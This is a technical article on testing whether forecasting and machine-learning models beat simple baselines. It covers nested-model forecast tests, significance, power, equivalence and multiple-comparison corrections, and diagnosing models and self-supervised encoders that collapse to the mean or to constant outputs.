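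The correction brings the test's rejection rate much closer to its intended level. Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the larger model's extra inputs were useless and the test should have rejected the null hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected it less than 1% of the time in the median set, so it would also miss many models with real predictive content. The corrected test rejected it about 8% of the time, and between 5% and 10% in every set. The normal critical values are only approximate. Clark and West justify them with simulated values for 400 settings and say they have no formal proof. Their theory also assumes linear models fitted by least squares, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

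A model can pass the Clark–West test and still forecast worse than the baseline. Multiplying out the squares gives

f = 2(y − ŷ₁)(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁),

which is positive on average if the model tends to depart from the baseline in the right direction, however far it goes. Suppose the outcome is a signal s plus noise, the baseline predicts zero, and the model predicts 3s. Its expected squared error is higher than the baseline's by three times the average of s², but f averages six times that amount and is comfortably positive.

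The test therefore detects predictive content in the population, meaning the extra inputs would help if the model's parameters had their ideal values. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test whether the forecasts are better with the noisy estimated parameters. The table compares the two questions for the example above, with R = 100 and losses in units of σ².

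| True mean return | Loss of always predicting zero | Loss of the fitted average | Content in the population? | Better as fitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 1.0100 | no | no |
| 0.05σ | 1.0025 | 1.0100 | yes | no |
| 0.10σ | 1.0100 | 1.0100 | yes | equal |
| 0.20σ | 1.0400 | 1.0100 | yes | yes |

If the true mean is 0.05σ, a Clark–West test over a long enough evaluation period would correctly detect predictive content, but a user would still be better off predicting zero.

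Giacomini and White assume that the forecaster always trains on a window of fixed length, which keeps the estimation noise in the comparison. An ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic is then valid even for nested models. Clark and McCracken note that the method fails if the training data keep growing, because the estimation noise vanishes in the long run. The theory also assumes that the window is short compared with the number of test forecasts.

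A model and a baseline are exactly equal in accuracy only under very specific conditions, as the third row of the table suggests. Giacomini and White also test a stricter hypothesis, that the two are equally accurate given everything known when each forecast is made. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructs an example where this holds, mainly to show how unlikely it is. Rejecting exact equality is therefore not very informative by itself, and readers also need the size of the difference.

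Someone evaluating a finished network usually wants to know whether it beats the baseline with its current weights. If the weights are frozen and the test cases are new, the ordinary paired test is appropriate, and applying the Clark–West correction would be a mistake. For nested models that the forecaster keeps refitting, a significant win for the larger model on the ordinary test is also good evidence that it is more accurate, because, as a post in Estima's *DMARIANO* software forum thread notes, the uncorrected test is conservative at short horizons.

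A related problem arises when the baseline is the mean of the test targets, as in R². *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2017) compares a model's mean squared error with the variance of the target to find the horizon beyond which forecasts become useless. The paper shows that the Diebold–Mariano statistic does not follow a normal distribution in this comparison, and it proposes modified versions with different critical values.

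### Identical and nearly identical forecasts

If a model has collapsed to exactly the baseline's output, every differential is zero, so the mean and standard error are zero and the statistic is 0/0. Depending on the software, the user may see an error, a missing value or, because of rounding, an arbitrary number that looks like a result.

For the Brier score, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive how the noise depends on the gap between the two forecasts. If the model states p, the baseline states b and the event has probability q, the variance of the differential is

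4q(1 − q)(p − b)².

The noise in the differentials falls to zero as the model's prediction p approaches the baseline's prediction b. If a model nearly copies the baseline, its improvement may be too small to be useful and still be statistically significant, given enough cases.

Before running any test, an evaluator should count the cases where the model's and the baseline's outputs match and find the largest difference between them. If the outputs match in every case, the model is equivalent to the baseline on these data and there is no advantage to test. For models that may or may not coincide, *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) adds a random perturbation to both the numerator and the denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which makes a preliminary test for overlap unnecessary.

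### Counting right and wrong answers

When every answer is right or wrong and the baseline's success rate is known in advance, an exact binomial test is enough. Flipping a coin gets at least 15 of 20 yes-or-no questions right with probability 0.021, and at least 14 right with probability 0.058. A model therefore needs at least 15 correct answers to beat this baseline significantly in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

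McNemar's test compares the model's and the baseline's answers to the same questions. It ignores questions that both get right or both get wrong, since these don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the model and the baseline are equally accurate, each remaining question is equally likely to favour either one, so the evaluator applies a binomial test to those questions with a probability of one half.

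Finley's tornado forecasts differ from a constant forecast of "no tornado" only in the 100 cases where he forecast a tornado. He was right in 28 of them, and the constant forecast was right in the other 72. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 1 in 80,000, so Finley's forecasts were significantly less accurate than the constant forecast.

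By contrast, a permutation test of the same table confirms that Finley's warnings contained information. The evaluator keeps his forecasts as they are, shuffles the outcomes among the 2,803 cases many times and counts the hits each time. Shuffling removes any relationship between forecast and outcome but preserves the numbers of tornadoes and warnings. The shuffled data give 1.82 hits on average, with a standard deviation of 1.31. Finley's 28 hits are 20 standard deviations above that average.

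Permutation works for any score, including those with no simple formula for the standard error, such as kappa or resolution. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as well as the real data, counting the real data as one of the shuffles. A constant predictor scores the same on every shuffle, so its p-value is 1. (Shuffling the model's inputs is a different procedure, which tests whether the output depends on them.)

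Both calculations for Finley assume that the 2,803 cases are independent, but they are not, because one storm system can produce tornadoes in several districts on the same day. Shuffling whole days instead of single cases would keep cases from the same day together. His hits would still be far above chance, but probably by fewer than 20 standard deviations.

### Resampling whole tasks and episodes

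In agent benchmarks, steps from the same episode or questions from the same task may not be independent. If each episode has m steps, and the differences between the model's and the baseline's scores have a correlation of r within an episode, the variance of the mean difference is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be with independent steps. For 100 episodes of 50 steps with r = 0.1, this factor is 5.9, so the 5,000 steps give an estimate about as precise as 850 independent steps would.

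A bootstrap that resamples whole episodes accounts for this without an estimate of r. The evaluator draws 100 episodes at random with replacement, keeps all the steps of each, recalculates the difference between the model and the baseline, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting differences forms a 95% confidence interval.

To compare two models on fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues resample its 100 forecasting tasks 1,000 times. Each time, they use the same tasks for both models and recalculate one model's win rate against the other and its skill score with the other as the baseline. If the resulting interval excludes 50% for the win rate, or zero for the skill score, that is evidence of a real difference. They do not report intervals for each model's overall score, because these would not account for the models having faced the same tasks. Resampling treats the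 tasks as independent, which is fairly reasonable here because they come from 96 datasets and the benchmark avoids reusing a dataset at several forecast lengths.

Two other forecasting benchmarks, GIFT-Eval and TIME, do reuse datasets in this way. GIFT-Eval's 97 test cases come from only 55 combinations of dataset and sampling frequency, 21 of which appear at three forecast lengths each. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) therefore resample combinations instead of cases. They draw separately from the combinations with one forecast length and those with three, so that each of the 10,000 resamples has the same number of each as the benchmark.

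One study tested whether a plain transformer could match the leading forecasting networks. On GIFT-Eval, its MASE was 1.013 times that of Chronos-2, with an interval from 0.987 to 1.041. Comparisons with two other leading networks, and with all three on a score for the whole predicted distribution, also gave intervals that included 1. The transformer's advantage over the seasonal naive forecast is clearly more than chance. Its MASE was 0.712 times the baseline's, and the ratio had a standard deviation of about 0.20 across cases. Even counting only 55 independent units, the advantage is roughly ten standard errors.

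These intervals estimate how much the results might vary with a different selection of datasets. They don't include variation between training runs, because Wen and colleagues trained each full-size model only once. Including it would require training several copies of each model with different random seeds, then resampling the copies as well as the datasets.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 52% on questions where guessing gives 50%. With n independent questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of 0.5/√n. At n = 4,900 this is 0.71 percentage points, so a two-sided test at the 5% level calls the model better than chance if it scores above 50 + 1.96 × 0.71 = 51.4%. The model's expected score of 52% is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, and it will therefore pass about 80% of the time. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test.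 The general formula for 80% power is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a))]²/(a − 0.5)²,

where a is the true accuracy.

| True accuracy | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

Halving the advantage quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. If the questions come in groups of ten about the same passage, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the number needed for 52% accuracy rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 4,900 to about 13,700.

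When the baseline is another set of answers, as in McNemar's test, the number of questions needed also depends on how often the model and the baseline disagree. Detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 9,800 questions if they disagree on half of them, but only about 2,000 if they disagree on a tenth. The second comparison is less noisy because the difference in score is zero on 90% of the questions.

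For probability forecasts, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use their variance formula to calculate how many questions are needed to show that an agent beats a market price. They assume outcomes near 50–50 and forecasts that typically differ from the price by 0.15. Under these assumptions, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 350 questions to detect a Brier score advantage of 0.02 with 80% power, and about 1,400 to detect an advantage of 0.01. In their simulation with 350 questions, three agents scored 0.003 to 0.005 better than the market, and none of the differences was significant.

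Even perfect knowledge of the odds does not shorten the test much. If an agent always states the true probability and the market is always wrong by 0.15, the agent's expected advantage is 0.15² = 0.0225. By the same formula, confirming that advantage takes about 275 questions. The formula treats the set of questions as fixed. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new questions will need more, because they must also account for how the agent's advantage varies between questions.

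### Why a non-significant result does not prove collapse

With 500 questions, a test has only about a 14% chance of detecting that a model with a true accuracy of 52% beats the baseline. A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that the model is guessing, but researchers can easily conclude that it is, especially if the loss curve is also flat.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the model and the baseline differ by enough to matter. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest advantage that would be too small to matter, such as two percentage points. The two count as equivalent only if the data reject both the hypothesis that the model is better by at least the margin and the hypothesis that it is worse by at least the margin. With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within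 the margin, here between −2 and +2 percentage points.

A model that scores 50.3% on 4,900 questions has a 90% interval from 49.1% to 51.5%. This lies within the margin of 48% to 52%, so the evaluator can say that the model is practically equivalent to guessing. A score of 50.4% on 500 questions has an interval from 46.7% to 54.1%, which is too wide to show either that the model differs from chance or that it is practically equivalent to guessing. On 100,000 questions, a score of 50.5% has an interval from 50.2% to 50.8%, so the model is significantly above chance but still practically equivalent to guessing.

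Showing that a model is equivalent to the baseline, meaning within a chosen margin of it, takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of that size. If a model is guessing, about 5,400 questions give an 80% chance of showing that its accuracy is within two percentage points of 50%. Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one wide enough to make almost any model count as equivalent.

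A model can match the baseline's accuracy without having collapsed. On the 1,000 cases with 100 positives, a detector with 60 hits and 60 false alarms is right 900 times, as often as one that always answers "no". But its Peirce's index is 0.53, and its answers depend on the case. Establishing collapse requires an equivalence test on a score that is zero for every constant predictor. It also requires inspecting the outputs, because random answers score about zero too.

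### The best of many models

If researchers run one independent test at the 5% level on each of 20 models that are only as good as the baseline, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. On 500 yes-or-no questions, the best of 20 models guessing at random has an expected accuracy of about 54%. The count of tests should cover every checkpoint, metric and prompt the researchers tried, not only those in the final paper. Leaderboards have the same problem. If all 527 ForecastBench entries had been exactly as good as the market price, about 13 would have appeared significantly better in two-sided tests at the 5% level, which is why Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

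The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Wen and colleagues report 14 intervals for TIME, seven of which exclude 1, and state that they have not adjusted them. The corrected level would be 0.05/14 = 0.0036. Approximate p-values calculated from the widths of the intervals suggest that only two of the seven results would remain significant. In both, the version of their transformer with more training data beats Timer-S1 by 5% to 6%. The same version's 2% advantage over TimesFM-2.5 on the score for whole distributions has a p-value of about 0.025, so it would not remain significant.

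Bonferroni's correction is too strict when the models are similar. Twenty checkpoints from one training run may make nearly the same forecasts and amount to only two or three separate attempts. Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, takes this into account by testing whether the best of the models really beats the baseline:

1. Calculate each model's average advantage over the baseline and note the largest.
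2. Resample the test cases, using the same cases for every model, and recalculate the advantages.
3. Subtract each model's original advantage from its new one, so that the resampled data represent models with no true advantage, and note the largest result.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the largest result is at least as big as the original one.

Similar models rise and fall together in the resamples, so adding a near copy hardly changes the largest value.

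Adding bad models can weaken the reality check. Step 3 treats even a terrible model as equal to the baseline, and if the model's losses are also erratic, it will often have the largest value in a resample. Peter Hansen's 2005 version divides each advantage by its standard error and stops clearly inferior models from affecting the threshold. According to Clark and McCracken, Hansen's test has more power than White's and is less sensitive to especially poor forecasts. They add that neither test is meant for models that contain the baseline as a special case, which rules out many comparisons between refitted models and a constant.

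With enough data, it is easier to choose the best model on validation data and test only that model on cases not used to choose it. A single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but researchers need one again if they try more models on the same test set.

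## Models that predict the average

Training on squared error pushes a model towards the conditional mean, the average outcome among cases with the same input, because that prediction has the lowest expected error. Suppose half of all cases turn out +1 and half −1, and the input doesn't help predict which. A prediction of c has an expected squared error of ½(c − 1)² + ½(c + 1)² = c² + 1, which is lowest at c = 0, even though no outcome is 0. A model that guesses +1 or −1 at random produces realistic outcomes, but it is off by 2 half the time, so its expected squared error is 2 instead of 1. In general, a random draw from the true distribution of outcomes for an input has twice the expected squared error of the mean.

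Now suppose the input contains a cue that gives the right sign 90% of the time. The conditional mean is 0.8 or −0.8, depending on the cue, and predicting it reduces the error to 0.36. These predictions still match no real outcome, but they use the input and have an R² of 0.64. A model that predicts 0 regardless of the cue has collapsed to the overall mean and has an R² of zero. Only the second model is degenerate. The first minimizes squared error, though a user who needs realistic outcomes may want something else.

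### Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes

Biologists can silence or activate a gene, which they call a perturbation, and then measure the expression (roughly, the activity) of thousands of genes in each cell. Testing every gene and every pair of genes would take too many experiments, so several groups have trained networks to predict the results. Some of these networks are foundation models, pretrained on data from millions of cells.

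Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE) and two other deep networks (GEARS and CPA) with very simple rules. Their first dataset covers 100 single genes and 124 pairs, activated in a line of leukaemia cells. They fine-tuned the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, predicted the other 62 pairs, and repeated this for five random splits. The additive baseline just sums the two separate effects:

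level after A and B = (level after A) + (level after B) − (level in control cells).

All seven models had substantially larger errors than a baseline that adds a pair's two separate effects and uses no data on pairs. This baseline cannot predict interactions, where a pair's effect differs from that sum. But no model found interactions better than a second baseline, which predicts no change from the control cells.

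The additive baseline is strong and varies with the input, so losing to it is not evidence of collapse. The model's predictions are better evidence. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary between perturbations, and those of GEARS and scFoundation varied considerably less than the measurements.

The second test used three datasets and single genes that were absent from training. None of the deep models in this test consistently beat the simplest baseline, which predicts the average expression profile across the training perturbations. A linear model consistently beat everything else when it represented each perturbation using results from another perturbation dataset, so it was possible to predict better than the average.

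The comparison used only four datasets, and UCE, scBERT and Geneformer were not designed for this task. However, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code, and Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, independently found a simple baseline that outperformed the best deep models.

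### Why the mean scores so well

*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) traces the mean's high scores to two problems with the usual metrics. One is biased controls. Researchers often report a delta correlation, which they calculate by subtracting the control cells' average profile from both the predicted and the measured profile, then correlating the two differences across genes. But perturbed cells often differ from controls in ways that have little to do with which gene was perturbed. In one dataset examined in *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025), 46% of perturbed cells were in the G1 phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of control cells.

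If this shared shift accounts for a fraction g of the variance in a perturbation's changes across genes, and the rest is unrelated to it, then always predicting the shared shift gives a delta correlation of √g. With g = 0.5, a model that ignores the identity of the perturbed gene scores 0.71. Mejia and colleagues confirmed the effect by artificially shrinking and widening the gap between control and perturbed cells in two real datasets. The score from predicting the mean tended to rise with the gap (correlations of 0.63 and 0.58).

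For unseen single genes, Viñas Torné and colleagues found that the mean had a higher delta correlation than CPA, GEARS and scGPT on all ten of their datasets. When they scored only the 20 most affected genes, scGPT beat the mean on three datasets. Those three have little shared shift, which fits the explanation that the mean scores well by capturing shared shift.

The other problem is that most perturbations change few genes, so the changes can contribute less to the total error than measurement noise does. Suppose a perturbation changes 25 of 8,192 genes by one unit each, and measurement noise has a variance of 0.01 per gene. A prediction with none of these changes has a total squared error of about 25 + 82 = 107. A perfect prediction of the true levels still has an error of about 82, so predicting every change correctly removes less than a quarter of the error. A repeat of the experiment,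 used as the prediction, would add its own noise and have an error of about 164, which is worse than the mean's 107.

This also happens with real data. Mejia and colleagues built a technical duplicate by randomly splitting each perturbation's cells and using one half to predict the other. On one dataset, the duplicate had the highest unweighted error of all their baselines, even though it was the most informative.

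### Weighted metrics and retraining

To fix this, they weight each gene's squared error by how clearly the perturbation affects that gene. They compute a t-statistic comparing cells with this perturbation to all other perturbed cells, take its absolute value, rescale it to between 0 and 1, square it, and make the weights sum to 1. If only the 25 affected genes in the example had any weight, the mean's error would be 1.01 per gene and the duplicate's would be 0.02.

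They also define a weighted R² for changes relative to the average perturbed cell instead of the control. Let δ be a gene's true change, w its weight and δ̄ the weighted mean change. The mean baseline predicts zero change for every gene, so it scores

1 − Σwδ²/(Σwδ² − δ̄²),

which is never above zero. The control average and the average perturbed cell serve as negative baselines, and the technical duplicate estimates how well any model could do given the experiment's noise. With the weights, the control average comes last, the mean scores about zero and the duplicate comes first.

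Mejia and colleagues then retrained GEARS with the weighted error as its loss. On gene pairs, the weighted test error was lower by a factor of 2.5 than after training with ordinary squared error, and the median weighted R² rose from −0.068 to 0.555, close to the duplicate's. The predictions also recovered much of the real variance between perturbations. Some gain was expected because the new loss was also used for scoring, but an unweighted correlation on the affected genes improved as well. On unseen single genes the gain was smaller, and the retrained model outperformed the mean on the 5% of perturbations with the most affected genes.

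Weighting the error changes the average that an uncertain model predicts, but the model still predicts an average. Suppose a model cannot distinguish ten perturbations, and a gene rises by 1 in one of them and stays the same in the other nine. Unweighted squared error is lowest when the model predicts 0.1 for all ten. If the gene's weight is 1 where it changes and 0.01 where it does not, the best prediction is 1/(1 + 9 × 0.01) = 0.92, which is far too high for the nine perturbations that leave the gene unchanged. Larger predicted effects are therefore not enough to show that a model is better at distinguishing perturbations.

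### The dispute since 2025

In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested whether 13 metrics separate positive from negative controls across 14 datasets. On the metrics that do, deep models beat the mean, control average and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline.

Two of the original critics discuss this argument in their slides *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, 2025). They accept that shared shifts inflate the mean's delta correlation and that noise can dominate a score over all genes. But they object that scoring only the most affected genes leaves out all negative examples, so the score does not penalize a model for predicting changes in genes that did not change. This objection seems right, and it is a reason to report both kinds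 of score.

Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. On the gene-pair data from the first test above, they also saw no clear benefit from foundation models. On a larger dataset, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, some models did no better than simple baselines and others did much better. In one cell line, the best model closed 77% of the gap between the training mean's error and the estimated experimental error. It used a simple nearest-neighbour rule, averaging the responses to similar genes, with similarity based on a network of known protein interactions. GEARS and several more elaborate generative methods did not beat it. Models can clearly beat the mean, but much of the improvement comes from prior biological knowledge and larger datasets.

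In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (November 2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues investigated where the models' accuracy comes from. They paired three pretrained encoders with the decoder from STATE, a recent perturbation model, and fitted a linear regression to the same decoder inputs. The table shows delta correlations averaged over four cell lines. "Far" perturbations are those whose measured response is unlike every training response.

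| Predictor | All test perturbations | Far perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 0.257 | 0.073 |
| SE-600M, decoder | 0.374 | 0.093 |
| SE-600M, linear | 0.377 | 0.148 |
| scGPT, decoder | 0.337 | 0.071 |
| scGPT, linear | 0.367 | 0.140 |
| Tahoe-x1, decoder | 0.438 | 0.140 |
| Tahoe-x1, linear | 0.398 | 0.159 |

All three decoders beat the training mean overall, so they are not simply predicting it. They mostly succeed on new perturbations that resemble ones seen in training. On perturbations far from those, they lose most of their accuracy and do worse than the linear regressions.

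The training mean is also a weak baseline here, because the decoders had seen the test perturbations in the other three cell lines. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) uses a stronger baseline for a similar task, each perturbation's average effect in other cell lines. This baseline had a higher delta correlation than every trained model, the best of which scored 0.515.

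*The Delta Gap* (2026) reports a delta correlation on unseen genes of 0.076 for GEARS and 0.267 for the training mean. Averaging the training responses most similar to the true response would score 0.592, so there is still plenty of room for improvement, but finding those responses requires knowing the true one. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out" on foundation models for this task.

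### Weather forecasts that fade and blur

In weather forecasting, a model can drift towards the average for a good reason. The further ahead the forecast, the less today's weather helps to predict the outcome, and the closer the conditional mean comes to climatology. In the earlier example of a series whose correlation with its past starts at 0.9, the correlation falls to 0.35 after ten steps. The best mixture of climatology and persistence then goes only 35% of the way from the long-run mean to the last value, and its variance is 12% of the variance of the outcomes, falling to 0.2% at thirty steps.

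ChaosBench is a benchmark from the climate research centre LEAP for forecasts weeks to months ahead. Its project page reports that leading weather models "collapse to climatology" at this range. Some do worse than climatology. Averaging cannot explain this worse performance, because the true conditional mean never has a higher expected squared error than the overall mean.

Minimizing squared error produces blurred forecasts when location is uncertain. Suppose a storm with 40 mm of rain an hour will hit one of four towns, all equally likely. The conditional mean is 10 mm in every town, with a total squared error of 30² + 3 × 10² = 1,200. A sharp forecast that picks one town at random has an expected error of ¾ × 2 × 40² = 2,400. The blurred forecast has half the expected error, but it would never trigger a warning set at 20 mm.

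Scoring a whole distribution avoids this incentive. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of an ensemble of forecasts is the members' average distance from the outcome, minus half their average distance from each other. Lower scores are better. In the example with outcomes of +1 and −1, always forecasting 0 scores 1, while an ensemble with half its members at each value scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

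Blurring also complicates comparisons between AI and physics-based weather models, because developers can train an AI model on the same error measure that evaluators will use. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) converted both kinds of forecast into probabilities by the same statistical method and compared their continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS). The AI model GraphCast still beat the leading European physics-based model, so its advantage did not come only from blurring.

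Generative models start from random noise and produce a different plausible future for each draw, which should keep their forecasts sharp, but tuning can undo this. In *AlignPre*, Yu, Lin and Li (2026) tuned a generator of short-range rainfall forecasts on two scores, the critical success index (the ratio that Gilbert rejected) and the share of forecast events that are false alarms. When these were the only objectives, both scores improved, but the rain fields blurred, and the ensemble's spread and its detail at scales below 96 km dropped sharply.

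The cause is that the tuning objective scores each forecast separately. An ensemble's expected loss is the average of its members' losses, which cannot be lower than the loss of the single best forecast, so the generator gains nothing by responding to the noise. Yu and colleagues also derive what that best forecast looks like. Let q be the probability that rain at some point exceeds a threshold, and κ the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. On a smooth scale from 0 (no event) to 1 (event), the best output is

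q/(q + κ(1 − q)).

When a storm's position is uncertain, q varies gradually over a wide area, and the forecast does too.

They fixed this by penalizing the model for moving away from the original generator. The penalty preserved the spread and fine detail while keeping clear gains on both scores. On one-hour forecasts, the final system, which also changes the sampling, raised the critical success index from 0.413 to 0.461 but worsened the CRPS from 4.91 to 5.36.

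### Checks that expose averaging

One check is to divide the variance of the predictions by the variance of the outcomes. The ratio is zero for a collapsed model and equals R² for the true conditional mean, so a good squared-error model should have a ratio below 1 when the outcomes are noisy. With the 90% cue, the ratio and R² are both 0.64. If a model has the right average but its R² is higher than its variance ratio, it has shrunk its predictions too far. For example, a model that predicts ±0.4 from the cue has an R² of 0.48 and a ratio of 0.16, and stretching its predictions would lower its error.

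Sorting cases by outcome is a less reliable check. *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (Shoeibi and Yousefi, 2026) describes "mean collapse" in a network with an R² of 0.08 that predicted too high for the lowest fifth of outcomes and too low for the highest fifth. The network was weak, but any conditional mean that doesn't predict outcomes perfectly shows the same pattern. For example, the best possible predictions from the 90% cue average 0.64 among cases that turn out +1. Sorting cases by prediction is safer, because the outcomes in each group should then average to the predicted value.

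Each member of an ensemble should vary about as much as real outcomes do, and the spread between members should match the typical error of the ensemble mean. Yu and colleagues checked whether the spread matched the error, and compared the forecasts' variation at each spatial scale with that of the radar images.

Evaluators can also compare a model's predictions for different inputs with each other. Viñas Torné and colleagues noticed that the models' predicted changes for different perturbations resembled each other and the overall mean. This is a warning sign only if the measured responses are less alike than the predictions, since some datasets contain perturbations of related genes with similar effects. Viñas Torné and colleagues measure similarity in the data as the average cosine between each perturbation's shift from control and the overall shift. Evaluators can compute the same average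 for the predictions and compare the two.

The most demanding check scores only what is specific to each case. For perturbations, this means subtracting the average perturbed profile before computing a correlation, or checking whether a prediction is closer to the right measured profile than to the others. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses the second approach, with a score called centroid accuracy. If the score is the share of other profiles that are further from the prediction than the right one is, a model that always predicts the same profile averages exactly 1/2, because it ranks the profiles in the same order every time.

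Adding random noise to a collapsed model's output could make its variance and similarity look normal, but would not help the model match predictions to the right cases. But even a good case-specific score can have a trivial source. In Shoeibi and Yousefi's validation data, the number of cells measured for each perturbation explained 43% of the variance in effect strength, while four summaries of the size of the measured response explained 26%.

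## Learned representations and world models that collapse

A model that always predicts the average of its measured targets has a mean squared error equal to their variance. That error can fall to zero if the model also produces the targets, as many networks trained on unlabelled data do.

In self-supervised learning, a network learns without human labels by predicting one part or version of an example from another. Many such networks predict embeddings, which are vectors that a learned encoder computes from the inputs, instead of raw pixels or words. A predictor tries to compute the embedding of one view from that of another. The views might be two crops of a photograph or successive frames of a video. These networks are often called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. They are appealing because the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of every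 leaf on a tree.

The same freedom allows a trivial solution. If f is the encoder, g the predictor and x and x′ are two views, the loss is the average of

‖g(f(x)) − f(x′)‖².

In the representation collapse described in the first section, the encoder maps every input to the same vector c and the predictor returns c, so every term is zero.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, showed how easily training can lead to this solution. They trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with and without a stop-gradient. A stop-gradient treats the target embedding as fixed when computing how to change the weights. Without it, the loss quickly reached its lowest possible value and the outputs became constant. A linear classifier trained on those constant embeddings was 0.1% accurate, the same as guessing. A classifier trained on embeddings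 from the network with the stop-gradient was 67.7% accurate.

### Keeping the encoder from collapsing

Early methods such as SimCLR used contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar representations to two views of one image and different representations to different images. A constant encoder can't represent different images differently. This approach worked best with thousands of images in each batch. Chen and He's stop-gradient doesn't require comparing different images. It changes the path of training but doesn't remove the constant solution, and it didn't prevent collapse when they removed the predictor.

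Other methods change the loss. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compute correlations between the embeddings of two views across a batch. Their loss pushes each dimension's correlation with itself towards 1 and its correlation with every other dimension towards 0. *VICReg* (2021) uses a variance term to keep each dimension spread out and a covariance term to discourage dimensions from duplicating each other. In a recent implementation, the variance term for a dimension with variance V across the batch is

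max(0, 1 − √(V + 0.0001)).

The variance term is 0.99 for a constant dimension and zero once the variance reaches about 1. The covariance term is the average squared covariance between different dimensions.

These terms work only if they have enough weight. Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, varied the weight μ of the variance term in a network trained on small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 89.6% at the default μ = 1 and 76.6% at μ = 0.01, and every run at μ = 0.003 collapsed. With V in place of the square root, training collapsed at every weight tested up to 0.35. A constant encoder has nearly the same total loss in both versions, 1.98μ with the square root and 2μ with V. The results differ because of the gradients. As a dimension's spread shrinks, the gradient from V shrinks with it, while the gradient from the square root persists until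 the spread is very small.

Whether training escapes collapse therefore depends on how the weights change near the constant solution. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in a linear model with a stop-gradient and a target encoder that slowly follows the main one. In one dimension, the encoder multiplies its input by w and the predictor multiplies the result by p > 0. Let a be the mean square of the partly masked input and c the mean product of the masked and full inputs. Starting near zero, w grows if c > pa and shrinks to zero if c < pa. A smaller initial p therefore helps training escape collapse, as does masking that leaves the masked and full inputs more closely related. Experiments with more than 800 configurations on tabular data supported the predicted boundary.

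Collapse is still a practical problem. In *Clin-JEPA*, Yang, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model of intensive-care records and found that an untrained predictor pushed the encoder towards constant outputs. They avoided this by training the predictor alone first, then both together.

### Why the training loss does not reveal collapse

An encoder that collapses to a constant has zero loss under the plain prediction loss, on new examples as well as training data, so testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the collapse. The loss also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If the encoder halves every embedding and the predictor adjusts, the squared error falls to a quarter of its previous value, although the representation is no better.

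Adding a variance or covariance term penalizes a constant encoder, but the total loss can still be hard to interpret. Radha and Goktas (2026) point out in *UWM-JEPA* that such terms settle near a fixed value, so healthy and collapsed runs can have almost identical loss curves. Plotting each term separately is more informative, since a variance term stuck near its maximum is a clear warning of collapse.

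*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) is a partial exception. It replaces the variance and covariance terms with a penalty on embeddings that don't follow a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. In its ImageNet experiments, the total training loss correlated strongly with the accuracy of a linear classifier. A loss can help rank models when it penalises degenerate embeddings heavily enough, but that correlation has to be established for each method.

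### Standard deviation, effective rank and probes

The simplest diagnostic is the standard deviation of each embedding dimension across many inputs, which is zero for a constant encoder. Chen and He first scale each embedding to length 1. The squares of its d coordinates then add up to 1, so they average 1/d. Well-spread embeddings therefore have a standard deviation of about 1/√d per dimension, which is 0.022 for the 2,048 dimensions Chen and He use.

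This check misses dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings vary but only along a few directions. Effective rank measures how many directions the embeddings use. The evaluator arranges the embeddings in a matrix, computes its singular values σᵢ (the amount of spread along each independent direction) and divides each by their sum to get shares pᵢ. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

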